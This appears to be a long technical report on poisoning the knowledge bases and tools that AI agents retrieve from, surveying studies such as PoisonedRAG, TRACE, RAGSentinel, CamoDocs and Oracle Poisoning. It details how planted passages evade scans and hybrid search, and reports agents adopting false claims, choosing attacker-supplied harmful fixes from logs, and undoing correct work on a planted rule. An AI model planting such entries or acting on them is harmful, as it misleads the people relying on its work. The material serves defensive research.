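The first premise applies to much more than character counts, including a very capable language model that is given only the entry. Such a model may interpret the sentence about tax perfectly, but it can't determine which shop the entry is about.

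True entries vastly outnumber false ones in any normal knowledge base, so if a scan flags the same share of each, nearly all of its alarms are false.

In practice, false entries as a group won't look exactly like true ones. Let *D* be the share of false entries that a scan flags and *A* the share of true entries that it flags. Then

*D* − *A* ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference between the two groups in how often any feature, or any combination of features, occurs. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) For example, if 12% of false entries and 10% of true ones mention a limit in seconds, and the groups are otherwise alike, then no rule can catch false entries at a rate more than two percentage points above its false alarm rate. Moving the threshold changes *D* and *A*, but the gap between them never exceeds δ.

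The second premise fails for public facts. "The capital of the Netherlands is The Hague" is false in every knowledge base, and a model that learned geography in training can flag it. To do so, the model compares the entry with what it learned in training instead of looking for suspicious text. This check cannot catch false statements about a firm's own conventions, because those conventions were never in the training data.

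*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by testing an agent that looks for misinformation and poisoning in retrieved passages. The agent missed some poisoned passages, and it still missed them after changes to the thresholds, the weights or the amount of text retrieved. The paper calls this "an architectural limit, not a tuning failure" and concludes that detecting such passages requires outside knowledge, for instance from a structured knowledge base.

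### Whether a classifier can learn what lies look like

The argument depends on δ being small, which it may not be. The people or programs that write planted falsehoods may have habits, such as citing authorities too eagerly or sounding more certain than an engineer would. A classifier could learn these habits without knowing any of the facts.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write false passages to mislead automated fact-checkers, then ran FakeWatch, a fake-news classifier, on them. It flagged 53 of 2,000 false passages and 2 of 2,000 clean ones. It was therefore about 26 times as likely to flag a false passage as a clean one, but it still missed more than 97% of the false passages.

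If these rates carried over to a knowledge base of 10,000 entries, 10 of them false, the classifier would flag about 10 true entries and, on average, 0.3 false ones. Wu and colleagues also tried a collection of anomaly detectors on 100 false and 100 clean passages. The best one classified 68% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If it errs equally often on false and clean passages, it would catch about 7 of the 10 false entries and also flag about 3,200 true ones. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take more than 260 hours.

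These rates probably won't carry over, and they are more likely to overstate detection than understate it. Both tests used passages that a model had written from scratch to win an argument. Someone who changes one number in an existing runbook leaves the rest as the original engineer wrote it, so a classifier has almost no change in style to detect.

Qian also tested detectors on the fluent passages. One trained on examples of an older attack flagged 34.2% of them, and one that looks for outliers among the passages' vectors flagged 31.6%. Qian does not report how many clean passages the same detectors flag, so these figures are hard to interpret. The passages had also been optimised to rank highly in a search engine, and the detectors may have responded to traces of that.

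A filter based on GPT-4 flagged only 14.2%, even though one of the false claims was that Elton John wrote "Bohemian Rhapsody", which GPT-4 would surely have identified as false if asked. Perhaps the filter was judging how suspicious the text looked. Today's much stronger models would probably catch more errors about famous songs, but they have no more information about a private orders table than GPT-4 had.

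Writing habits also vary between authors. *Trustworthy RAG* notes that some of its scores depend on the style of the model that generated the text, so defenders must recalibrate them with new clean examples for each new model. Defenders also can't treat all machine-written text as suspect, because agents such as Microsoft's already write legitimate runbooks.

### The Poison Fountain test

Text filters have also faced a large amount of deliberately corrupted material. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code containing errors, which website owners can feed to AI companies' crawlers. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of its outputs, and three people checked a sample by hand. Of the 158 text documents in the sample, 69.6% contained a defect, most often broken logic or a made-up fact.

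The study tested filters that decide which web pages are good enough to train a language model on, not which documents belong in a knowledge base. The filters are still relevant here because they judge a page by its text alone.

A quality classifier from a public recipe called DCLM-baseline scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw web crawl. Filtering by perplexity would also have favoured the corrupted text, which had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web pages.

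Most Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, while a raw crawl contains a lot of junk, so the comparison mainly shows that the classifier favors tidy prose, not that it favors falsehoods. The complete DCLM-baseline procedure, which applies other rules as well, kept only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text, but it also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation. Most of the removals came from a single rule that requires most words in a document to contain a letter, which has nothing to do with accuracy.

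The results for code are a cleaner test because both sets contain the same kind of material. A filter for source code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In a hand-checked sample of the Poison Fountain code, 66.5% was defective before filtering, and 65.2% of what remained was defective afterwards. The filter discarded sound and broken code at nearly the same rate, as expected from the argument about shared features.

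Zhang and colleagues also asked six language models to find the defects, using the same written criteria as the human checkers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92. Stronger models may well narrow this gap for faulty logic and misused programming functions, since the document itself often contains evidence of those errors, but the false lag limit has no such internal flaw.

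### What the scans are still good for

The scans are still worth running. A lexical scan finds crude prompt injections in a fraction of a second, along with hidden characters that no human reviewer would spot. An entropy test catches many of the passwords that employees paste into wikis, which an agent could otherwise retrieve and repeat to the wrong person. Perplexity remains a good filter for machine-optimised gibberish. Together, the scans force an attacker to write a clean, plausible page, which takes more knowledge of the firm than pasting in a stock attack.

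A hit is also a reason to review the same account's other edits, including those that passed the scans.

Agent Knowledge's *Linting and review*, part of a draft standard for collections of documents that agents use, reasonably lists injection text and leaked credentials among the things to check automatically, along with broken links, missing fields and claims without a source. A program can easily detect that a pricing claim cites no source, but it can't determine from the page alone whether a cited source is right.

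According to its documentation, when its detector is unreachable, NVIDIA's scanner lets every prompt through without notifying the caller, so a firm should monitor whether the scanner is running. The firm should also label the result accurately, for example as "no injection or secret found". The label "clean" could lead people, and any agent that reads it, to trust the figures on the page.

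## What detectors that compare documents pick up

A scan that checks only an entry's text gives the same sentence the same result wherever it appears. A detector that also uses the user's question or the other retrieved passages has more information. For example, it could detect that four passages give a lag limit of 5 seconds and one gives 500. Researchers have built many such detectors, mostly to stop one attack, and their results depend heavily on the traces that this attack leaves.

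### PoisonedRAG and its traces

In the PoisonedRAG attack, which Zou and colleagues published in 2025, a planted passage has to meet two conditions: the search must retrieve it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's chosen answer after reading it. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a passage with one part for each condition. In the simpler version of the attack, which needs no access to the search system's inner workings, the first part repeats the question and the second asserts the false answer. With five such passages per question, the system returned the attacker's chosen answer to more than 90% of the targeted questions.

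Later measurements are mostly lower. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran the simpler version on five public question sets and got success rates of 62% to 91%. Munir and colleagues got 64% to 87% on three sets of general-knowledge questions (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO). Most of the tests in this section use the same three sets.

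A poisoned passage that contains the reader's question word for word stands out, because genuine documents rarely contain it. Poisoned passages written to promote one answer to one question also agree with each other and lie close together in vector space, because an encoder gives similar texts similar vectors.

Poisoned passages that repeat the question are very easy to find. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that drops any passage containing a near copy of the question. With the filter in place, PoisonedRAG and two other attacks succeeded on fewer than 12% of questions for every model and question set tested.

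The false runbook has neither trace. An attacker who changes 5 to 500 in an existing page doesn't have to make the page rank high in searches about database failure, because it already does. The attacker also doesn't need five pages, because the firm itself relies on one.

### Mixing keyword and vector search

Some attackers use a program to adjust a passage word by word until its vector points towards the target question's vector. The passage then matches the question in vector space but may share few of its words, so a search that also counts shared words should rank it lower. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this with a combined score:

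score = α · *v* + (1 − α) · *b*

Here *v* is the vector similarity and *b* is the score from BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. For each question, both are rescaled to range from 0 to 1, and α is the weight of *v*.

Thornton ran 50 attacks on 67,941 posts from a security forum. Each attack planted two documents that work as a pair, and the pair counted as retrieved only if both documents reached the top five results. Search using vectors alone retrieved 19 of the 50 pairs (38%), and search with α at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 retrieved none.

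Thornton then optimised the documents for both kinds of search at once and reports that 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded against the mixed search. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 38%, because they count only attacks whose documents also stay out of the results for most harmless questions. By that stricter measure, 6% of attacks had succeeded against vector search alone. By the original measure, the improved attack got both documents into the results in all 25 trials.

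Mixed search also failed to keep out the simpler, vector-only attack on a collection of Wikipedia articles, where both documents appeared in the results in all 25 trials at every setting. These articles and the posts in the improved attack's trials were samples of 2,000 documents, where it is easier to reach the top five. The result on the full forum may therefore still hold, but it covers only one collection and one way of optimising text.

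Keyword search ranks documents higher for containing the words of the question, so it can hardly penalise them for it. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents that repeated the question and added some unrelated text. Their mixed search put at least one of them in the top ten for every question in one collection and for 91% in another. When they planted only one document, it reached the top ten for 100% and 89% of questions. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed.

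Sung and colleagues also tested documents that shared only some of the question's words. On long questions, planted documents that shared four of the main words (about 40%) reached the top ten results 89.5% of the time. Any page on the same subject will share that many words, whether or not its figures are correct.

Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents sharing too many words with the question. At a high threshold, it removes the documents that repeat the whole question. But pages that answer a question well also tend to use its words, and Sung and colleagues warn that filtering by overlap may sharply reduce the quality of ordinary results.

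### An answer that recurs

Other defences wait until the search has finished and then compare the retrieved passages with each other. TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe, assumes that an attacker's passages all push the same answer. If so, the words of that answer should have a strong effect on the model in several passages. TRACE measures the effect of each token in a passage as follows:

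influence(*x*ᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(*y* | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ) ‖

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the vectors of the passage's tokens, *y* is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and P is the probability the model assigns to *y* given the passage. ∇ is the gradient with respect to *x*ᵢ, and the double bars denote its length. A high value means that a slight change to the token's vector would change the probability a lot. Calculating this value requires the model's weights, so a firm that rents a closed model would have to run TRACE on a different one.

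The method ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question. It takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, joins neighbouring ones into phrases, and keeps any phrase that appears in enough of the passages. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining phrase in place of *y*. The method raises an alarm if the same word is again influential in several passages.

Chen and colleagues tested this on PoisonedRAG with five retrieved passages. In a balanced setting, a phrase had to appear in four passages and pass the second check in three. These are the averages for three small open models:

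| Planted passages among the five | Share of questions with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 13% |

The alarm went off slightly less often with one planted passage than with none, so an alarm at this setting is not evidence of a single false entry. Lower thresholds raised the alarm rate for one planted passage to 68%. However, TRACE picked out a word from the attacker's answer in only 8% of these cases, so something else must have set off most of the alarms.

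False alarms are a problem even for the attack TRACE handles best. If an attacker targets one question in 1,000 and plants all five passages, the 13% false alarm rate produces about 150 false alarms for each correct one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a screen before other checks.

The TRACE paper states that TRACE can't determine whether a claim that several passages agree on is true. In a test on 17 sets of clean passages, each with at least three that supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. A firm that correctly states its 5-second limit on several pages may therefore get more alarms about it than a firm that states it once.

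### Agreement as reassurance

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on nearly the opposite assumption from TRACE. It treats agreement among the passages as a sign that they are genuine and discards the outliers. If five passages all contained the same claim, TRACE might flag them, but RAGSentinel would find no outlier.

RAGSentinel uses a separate encoder to turn the question into a vector, first alone and then together with each passage. The difference between the two vectors represents what the passage adds. RAGSentinel limits unusually large differences and subtracts the average, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. A few outliers can shift this point much less than they can shift an ordinary average. RAGSentinel scores each passage by its distance from the median and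 from its nearest neighbours, and sends at most half of the passages (rounded up) to the language model.

Quan and colleagues prove that the selected half contains no planted passages if three assumptions hold:

1. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.
2. The genuine passages have similar vectors.
3. Every planted passage is some minimum distance from every genuine one.

The proof also requires the gap between the two groups to be large enough compared with the spread within the genuine group.

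The proof depends mostly on the third assumption. Quan and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a false claim leaves a geometric trace that rewording cannot erase. Their proof assumes the trace exists, and they concede in a remark beside it that a false document may not have one. Two runbooks that differ only in "5" and "500" probably have very similar vectors. A genuine page about another database could easily be further from the true runbook than the false one is.

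Within these limits, RAGSentinel did well in tests. Across three models and the three question sets, PoisonedRAG with one planted passage among ten succeeded on 32% to 61% of questions without a defence and on 3% to 11% with RAGSentinel. With two planted passages, the attack's success rate against RAGSentinel stayed below 14%. The defence sometimes lowers accuracy when there is no attack. One model's accuracy on MS-MARCO fell from 86% to 72%, though another's stayed at 82%.

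With four planted passages among ten, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Four is still a minority, so the first assumption held, and the others must have failed. The mathematics suggests why. The proof limits how far planted passages can drag the median, and this limit is proportional to

*k* / (*k* − 2*k*′)

where *k* is the number of retrieved passages and *k*′ the number of planted ones. For ten passages, the factor is 10/8 = 1.25 with one planted and 10/2 = 5 with four. To keep the same guarantee, the genuine passages would have to agree four times as closely. Documents that people wrote at different times for different purposes seldom agree that well.

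### Several filters in a row

Munir and colleagues combine three checks in TRIS, on the theory that a planted passage will rarely pass all of them. TRIS first groups the retrieved passages by their vectors from a second encoder and keeps the largest group. It then drops any passage whose opening 20 tokens overlap heavily with the question. A third, optional check has a language model answer the question without the retrieved passages and drops passages that strongly contradict its answer.

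The main test retrieved 50 passages per question from a collection that included five planted passages. The first two checks cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, the overlap check alone cut the rate to 4%, while grouping alone cut it to 33%.

The overlap check depends on the attacker repeating the question. When Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question, the search still returned almost all of the planted passages, but the check removed only about one passage per hundred questions. The attack then succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 45% without a defence. Adding the third check lowered the success rate to 15% and improved accuracy, but took 16 to 19 seconds per question.

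The third check offers little protection for private facts, which the model has never seen. Munir and colleagues tried it on ten questions about events that happened after the model was trained, and it abstained on all ten. It therefore discarded no genuine passages, but it would presumably let the false runbook through too.

An older defence, TrustRAG, has the opposite problem of discarding genuine documents. It removes tight clusters of passages and passages that contradict the model's training data. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that could not have been in any model's training data. With no attack at all, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. On HotpotQA, where models can answer many of the questions without retrieval, it discarded only 13%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A company that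 chose TrustRAG for its results on well-known facts could find that it discards most of the company's own documents.

TRIS also works poorly when it has few passages to compare, because it can't group them reliably. When the search returned only five passages, the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions. With ten or more, it succeeded on 3% to 4%.

### Attacks without the usual traces

Jung and colleagues built CamoDocs to test planted documents that neither repeat the question nor lie close together. They planted ten documents per question and tested seven defences. The table gives the share of HotpotQA questions on which each attack succeeded against one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

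| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop passages that repeat the question | 8% | 75% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 55% | 59% |
| RobustRAG: read each passage in isolation, then combine | 53% | 53% |
| Isolation Forest: drop outlying vectors | 62% | 76% |
| Ask a language model to filter the passages | 60% | 71% |
| Rerank with a slower model | 62% | 62% |
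| TrustRAG | 8% | 29% |

Only two of the defences did well against PoisonedRAG, and both rely on traces that CamoDocs avoids. Voting and RobustRAG let through more than half of the attacks from either method. With ten planted documents per question, the false passages can easily form a majority of those retrieved, but RobustRAG assumes that they are a minority.

Avoiding the traces has two drawbacks for the attacker, neither of which applies to an employee who edits one number in a runbook. The first is a lower success rate on some datasets. CamoDocs succeeded on average 61% to 63% of the time on HotpotQA, but only 32% to 35% on Natural Questions and 25% to 26% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG averaged 42% to 46% on the last two against the same seven defences, largely because repeating the question helps a document rank highly. The second drawback is that CamoDocs documents are partly garbled, with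 an average perplexity of about 400, so an ordinary perplexity scan would probably catch many of them.

A detector could instead look for signs of poisoning in the finished answer. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a long report with citations. They simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words to one search result from a site that anyone can edit, such as Reddit. When the altered result reached the agent, the report named the attacker's invented product or business in 38% to 51% of cases. One report on Mexican food in Austin recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist, alongside real ones.

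The researchers then compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score that gives identical texts a 1. The averages for the three agents ranged from 0.86 to 0.89. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored lower, from 0.72 to 0.80. A filter that flags unusual reports would therefore miss the poisoned ones.

This comparison makes the poisoned reports look better than it should, because the clean pairs answered different questions within the topic. Two reports on the same question would be fairly similar anyway, so a stricter test would compare the poisoned report with one from a second clean run. The conclusion is still plausible because the attack adds only about a sentence to a long report. The false churn definition would change even less. A quarterly report that gives churn as 8.3% instead of 10.0% could match the correct version in every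 other word, and the firm would have no correct version to compare it with.

### What a majority can settle

These comparisons look for signs of optimisation, coordination or disagreement; they don't test whether a claim is true. They can therefore miss a false claim that shows none of these signs and flag a true one that shows any of them. Suppose the retailer in Google's sample files has just changed its gross margin formula, and one page gives the new formula while four still give the old one. A majority filter would discard the correct page because the other four disagree with it.

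A simple vote shows what agreement can and can't do. Suppose an agent searches for when it may switch to the replica and gets back five passages, each stating a lag limit. The true limit is 5 seconds.

| False passages | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 for 5 seconds | Correct |
| 2 | 3 to 2 for 5 seconds | Correct, but one more false passage would reverse it |
| 3 | 3 to 2 for 500 seconds | Wrong, and the two true passages now look like the outliers |

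In practice, not every passage states the limit. If two passages are false and one of the three genuine ones mentions the replica without stating the limit, the vote is tied at 2 to 2.

A majority is convincing only if the passages are independent. If each of the five independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that three or more were wrong would be about 0.9%. If the other four were copied from the runbook, the chance would still be 10%, because one error would appear in all five. Copying is common in company documents, and agents that save notes on what they have read add more copies. An attacker may then need to edit only the original, because later copies will repeat the false content.

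More genuine copies of a fact make an attack harder. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adding many correct texts to the collections cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 62–91% to 3–11%, because the correct texts crowded most of the planted ones out of the search results. Another attack in the benchmark, CorruptRAG-AK, still succeeded on 12–44% of questions. Adding copies would also be awkward for a firm, which usually tries to keep each rule on one page so that staff don't have to update several. If nobody maintained the extra pages, they would soon disagree even without an attack.

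An internal runbook is therefore usually the only entry that states its limit. The search may return four other passages about the database, but if none gives a limit, the runbook's limit wins the vote 1 to 0. TRACE finds no recurring answer. RAGSentinel may find an outlier, but it has no second limit to compare with the first. If the search returns only the runbook, the assumption that fewer than half of the passages are planted holds only if the runbook is genuine, so the firm cannot use that assumption to check the runbook.

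## Which false claims models accept

If a search returns only one runbook on database failure and its lag limit is false, the outcome depends on the model that reads it. Models reject some false claims they retrieve, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that they do so mainly when they have other information to compare a claim with, and they often have none for a firm's own rules.

### Three levels of claim

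In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied AI agents that look for security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Their agent used a knowledge base of 8,651 write-ups in which people explain how they solved similar problems. The researchers planted write-ups that each contained a false claim, and counted a claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on it. They tested the agent on 11 practice challenges, in which it has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program, and on 11 vulnerabilities in real products. They ran most tests on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

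They explain the results by sorting claims into three levels:

1. The agent can check the claim against material at hand, such as source code or a configuration file.
2. The material at hand doesn't settle the claim, but the model can judge it from what it learned in training.
3. The claim depends on conditions the agent can't see, such as how one version of a library behaves when it runs, and the model hasn't reliably learned about them either.

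A claim's level depends on the claim itself, the material the agent can see, and what the model knows from training. Giving the agent another file adds to the material it can see, and a newer model usually knows more, so either change can move a claim to a lower level. Park and colleagues report that models almost never adopt claims at level 1 and almost always adopt claims at level 3, while adoption at level 2 varies between models.

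These are the results for the real vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerabilities | Adoption rate, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Three well-documented ones, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring | 0% for each |
| Seven that became public after the model's training data ended, including ones in SharePoint, OpenSSL and Oracle's business software | 100% for each |
| One in the database Redis, also after the training data ended | 0%, though an earlier Claude model adopted the claim |

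Most of the false claims described a safeguard that supposedly blocked the attack. For Log4j, a logging library with a notorious flaw from 2021, the supposed safeguard was in Java's runtime, where the agent couldn't observe it, just as it couldn't observe the inside of SharePoint. The agent still rejected the claim, presumably because its training data contained a lot about that flaw.

In the practice challenges, when the false write-up was the only source, agents from all three model families accepted its claim in all 23 combinations of family and challenge. They also acted on the claim. Some dismissed a real vulnerability as harmless, while others pursued a route that didn't exist or used a method that couldn't work.

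### How well the theory holds up

The results for real vulnerabilities can't fully test the theory, because Park and colleagues based the levels partly on the adoption they observed. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim about Redis, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts, so they put that claim at level 2. If the model had adopted it, as its predecessor did, they would presumably have put it at level 3, and the theory would have fitted equally well. A stronger test would have one team assign the levels before another team runs the agents.

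One of the practice challenges used a false claim about the database SQLite. Models from all three families accepted it when they had no other source, but in a full run with tools, the agent came across code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. The definition allows for this difference because the agent had seen different material, but nobody could have determined the level by reading the claim.

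The samples are also small, and the paper doesn't report how many runs each percentage is based on. If each vulnerability counts as one observation, then at 95% confidence, seven adoptions out of seven are compatible with a true rate as low as 59%, and none out of three is compatible with a rate as high as 71%. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for either rate. If documentation made no difference, the chance that all seven adoptions would fall among the eight recent vulnerabilities would be 8 in 330, or about 1 in 41.

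The 100% figure may reflect a lack of effort as well as a lack of evidence. None of the agents tried to find out exactly which version of a component was running or to test how it behaved. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that did so could turn many level 3 claims into level 1 claims. In a smaller test, an instruction to separate verified from unverified claims stopped nearly all adoption in five challenges.

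### When the false entry is the only source

Park and colleagues call it an "information monopoly" when the false entry is the agent's only source on a point. Agents always adopted level 3 claims under a full monopoly. They adopted fewer when competing documents were available, and none when source code or the model's own knowledge strongly contradicted the claim. The researchers sometimes had to create the monopoly by removing correct write-ups from the knowledge base.

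A company creates such monopolies without trying, because it keeps each rule on one page. This also makes editing a page more dangerous than adding one. If an attacker uploads a second runbook, the true one is still there to contradict it. Changing 5 to 500 in the existing runbook removes that competing evidence. An edit like this takes a few seconds, whereas the false write-ups took 30 to 60 minutes each to produce.

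Competing evidence means an attacker needs more false documents to have a large effect, but it does little to stop one who can plant several. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted false documents for an agent that writes long research reports. They measured the share of each report's claims that repeated the false story, giving more weight to the kinds of claim they expected to influence readers most. In a local document store without competing evidence, two or three false documents were enough for a large effect. Among real web pages, the effect grew more slowly as documents were added, but with five the averages were nearly the same, about 28% in the local store and 26% on the web.

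True documents also help less when the false one gives a reason to disregard them. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question that presented the false answer as an update to established knowledge. Across three question sets and four models, the system gave the false answer 61% to 91% of the time, most often on Natural Questions (86% to 91%) and least often on MS-MARCO (61% to 63%).

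These figures come from single runs on small models, and the document collections were mostly tiny. For Natural Questions, the search covered fewer than 130 genuine passages instead of the full 2.7 million. Lu and colleagues didn't establish why the models preferred the false answer. One plausible reason is that a model's training data goes out of date, so it is usually right to believe a newer document. For example, the retailer in Google's sample files changed its formula for gross margin, and a model that distrusted every update would get that figure wrong.

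### False records in a trusted database

Agents also query structured databases, which contain no prose to judge. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack in which someone corrupts such a database so that an agent reaches wrong conclusions through correct reasoning. The paper demonstrates the attack on a graph in production use that describes a company's software. The graph has 42 million nodes, which represent things such as functions and packages, and its links record relationships such as which function calls which.

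In the main scenario, three new records described a program that cleans its users' input before passing it to a database, but the cleaning function did not exist. Before the records were added, an agent answered that it couldn't confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it concluded that the risk of SQL injection, in which an outsider inserts database commands into ordinary input, "appears to be mitigated".

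The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned these false records, then asked each model 30 times whether SQL injection was mitigated. The models accepted the false claim in 269 of the 270 trials, and the other trial timed out. Six of those acceptances, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, came with caveats. If they are not counted as acceptances, that model's rate is 80%, while the other eight stay at 100%. The tool returned a fixed response, but the researchers found much the same rates when they repeated the test with a live graph database.

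Acceptance depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the program's security in general, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged on this open question instead of giving a verdict, so the lower rates don't mean that they had detected the false records. A question such as "What was churn last month?" needs a number, so the higher rates are probably the better guide for metric definitions.

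GPT-5.1 accepted the false claim in none of 30 trials when the data was pasted as text, but in every trial when the same data came through a tool. The method of delivery made almost no difference for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers suggest that models treat a tool's output as an observation instead of a claim that needs checking. A firm that tests a model by pasting a false entry into a chat window could get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to its agents.

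Models resisted one type of content, plainly insecure code. When false records presented such code as the company's standard practice, three models accepted it in only 0% to 20% of trials, because they recognised it as dangerous. This level 2 rejection depended on what the code did, not on where the record came from. In a separate test, the researchers made ordinary-looking changes to a few fields on a genuine record so that it described a function as secure, and the models accepted this in all 89 valid trials.

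The theory of levels fits these results fairly well. The agents could consult only the graph, and in a smaller test most of them stopped accepting the claim once they could also search the source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not compare the agents with human analysts, who might well have believed the same records if they had nothing else to consult.

### False explanations in system logs

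An agent investigating a fault relies on logs, the records of events in a running system. Logs are level 1 material, the kind of evidence that should expose a false claim in a runbook. But outsiders can add text to logs, because logs often record what a user typed or requested when something went wrong.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested what happens when text that an AI agent reads contains a plausible but wrong explanation of an error and a harmful fix. They ran 180 trials on three sample applications, with agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In about 90% of trials, the agent chose the attacker's fix, such as replacing a program with an older version that has known security holes. Even the most resistant combination of agent and model chose the attacker's fix 82% of the time.

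The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, which are instructions to apply the same kind of fix. None worked, even in the setting where false explanations had worked best, and the agents identified about half of the attempts as malicious. So these models still believed false diagnoses from untrusted sources, even though they were already good at recognising orders from them.

In some cases the agents made the false diagnosis more convincing. One looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't known, and added it to the explanation. An engineer asked to approve the fix would then see a correct technical detail in support of a false conclusion.

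Pasquini and colleagues developed a defense that stopped every attack in their tests. Before the agent is deployed, a program sends marked requests to the application and records where the marks appear in the logs, which identifies the places where outsiders can insert text. From then on, a filter replaces the text in those places with a neutral label, so the agent reads "User#12" instead of a username that contains a paragraph of false advice.

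The filter works because an application produces a limited set of log formats, each with identifiable fields, and because an agent can usually diagnose a fault without user-supplied text. Neither condition holds for a knowledge base. A runbook has no separate field for untrusted text because its author wrote all of it, and the agent needs what the author wrote. A filter that replaced "500 seconds" with "Limit#1" would hide a false limit from the agent, but it would also hide a true one. Pasquini and colleagues make the same point about systems that answer questions from documents.

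### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now at least a generation old. Later tests suggest that newer models do better at level 1 when they examine the evidence, but that they don't always do so.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, asked agents questions about small tables and falsified the results that their tools returned. The tables stayed correct, so an agent could always have found the right answer by reading the rows. With a GPT model, accuracy fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, depending on the software that ran the agent. On a smaller set of numerical tasks with falsified results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 68–85% right across three agent programs, while GPT-5.4-mini got 32–62% right in the same programs.

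Some of the falsifications resemble poisoned entries, such as ratios with the wrong denominator, as in the false churn definition, and outdated column descriptions. Across three models and three agent programs, agents answered correctly in 65% of the tasks with outdated descriptions. In about a third of the runs where such a description reached the agent, the agent adopted the wrong answer without noticing a problem or checking further.

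Checking again helps agents only if the second result is true. In a controlled test on 24 tasks, Tao and Yin let agents check again after a false first result. The agents answered correctly in 95 of 96 attempts when the second results were clean, and in none of 96 when the researchers had falsified those too.

Models differ in how often they check safety evidence before acting. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) gave models the option to read a safety report before they took an action. Claude Opus 4.8 read it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 69% and the older o3 in 48%. An agent following a runbook isn't offered a report and has to think of checking on its own, so these rates probably overstate how often models would check in cases of semantic poisoning.

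The strongest models of late 2026 can also search company records much more thoroughly. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested six models on questions about facts buried in such records, with no attacker involved. In one of two agent programs, Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 13, while none of the other four models did so in more than 6. On one question, which involved conflicting amounts, Fable 5.1 was correct in all six of its runs, and the other models were correct in only 1 of 30. Such a model might well notice that a false entry disagrees with other records, if there are any.

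A thorough agent can also check its work against the wrong standard. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), someone had correctly removed automatically generated files from a software project. A planted note described the removal as a mistake and gave a false rule that the project should keep everything when in doubt. GPT-5.6-Sol restored the files and carefully verified that it had restored all of them, but its checks did not test whether the rule was right. Across all the tests, which also used other kinds of false accusation, GPT-5.6-Sol damaged correct work in this way in 35% of runs, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

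The main difficulty at level 2 is that a model may have learned the correct answer and still not use it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts how research on this has shifted. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to ignore the change and answer from memory. In 2024, Xie and colleagues attributed that result to the crude swaps, since models readily accepted false evidence that was coherent and convincing.

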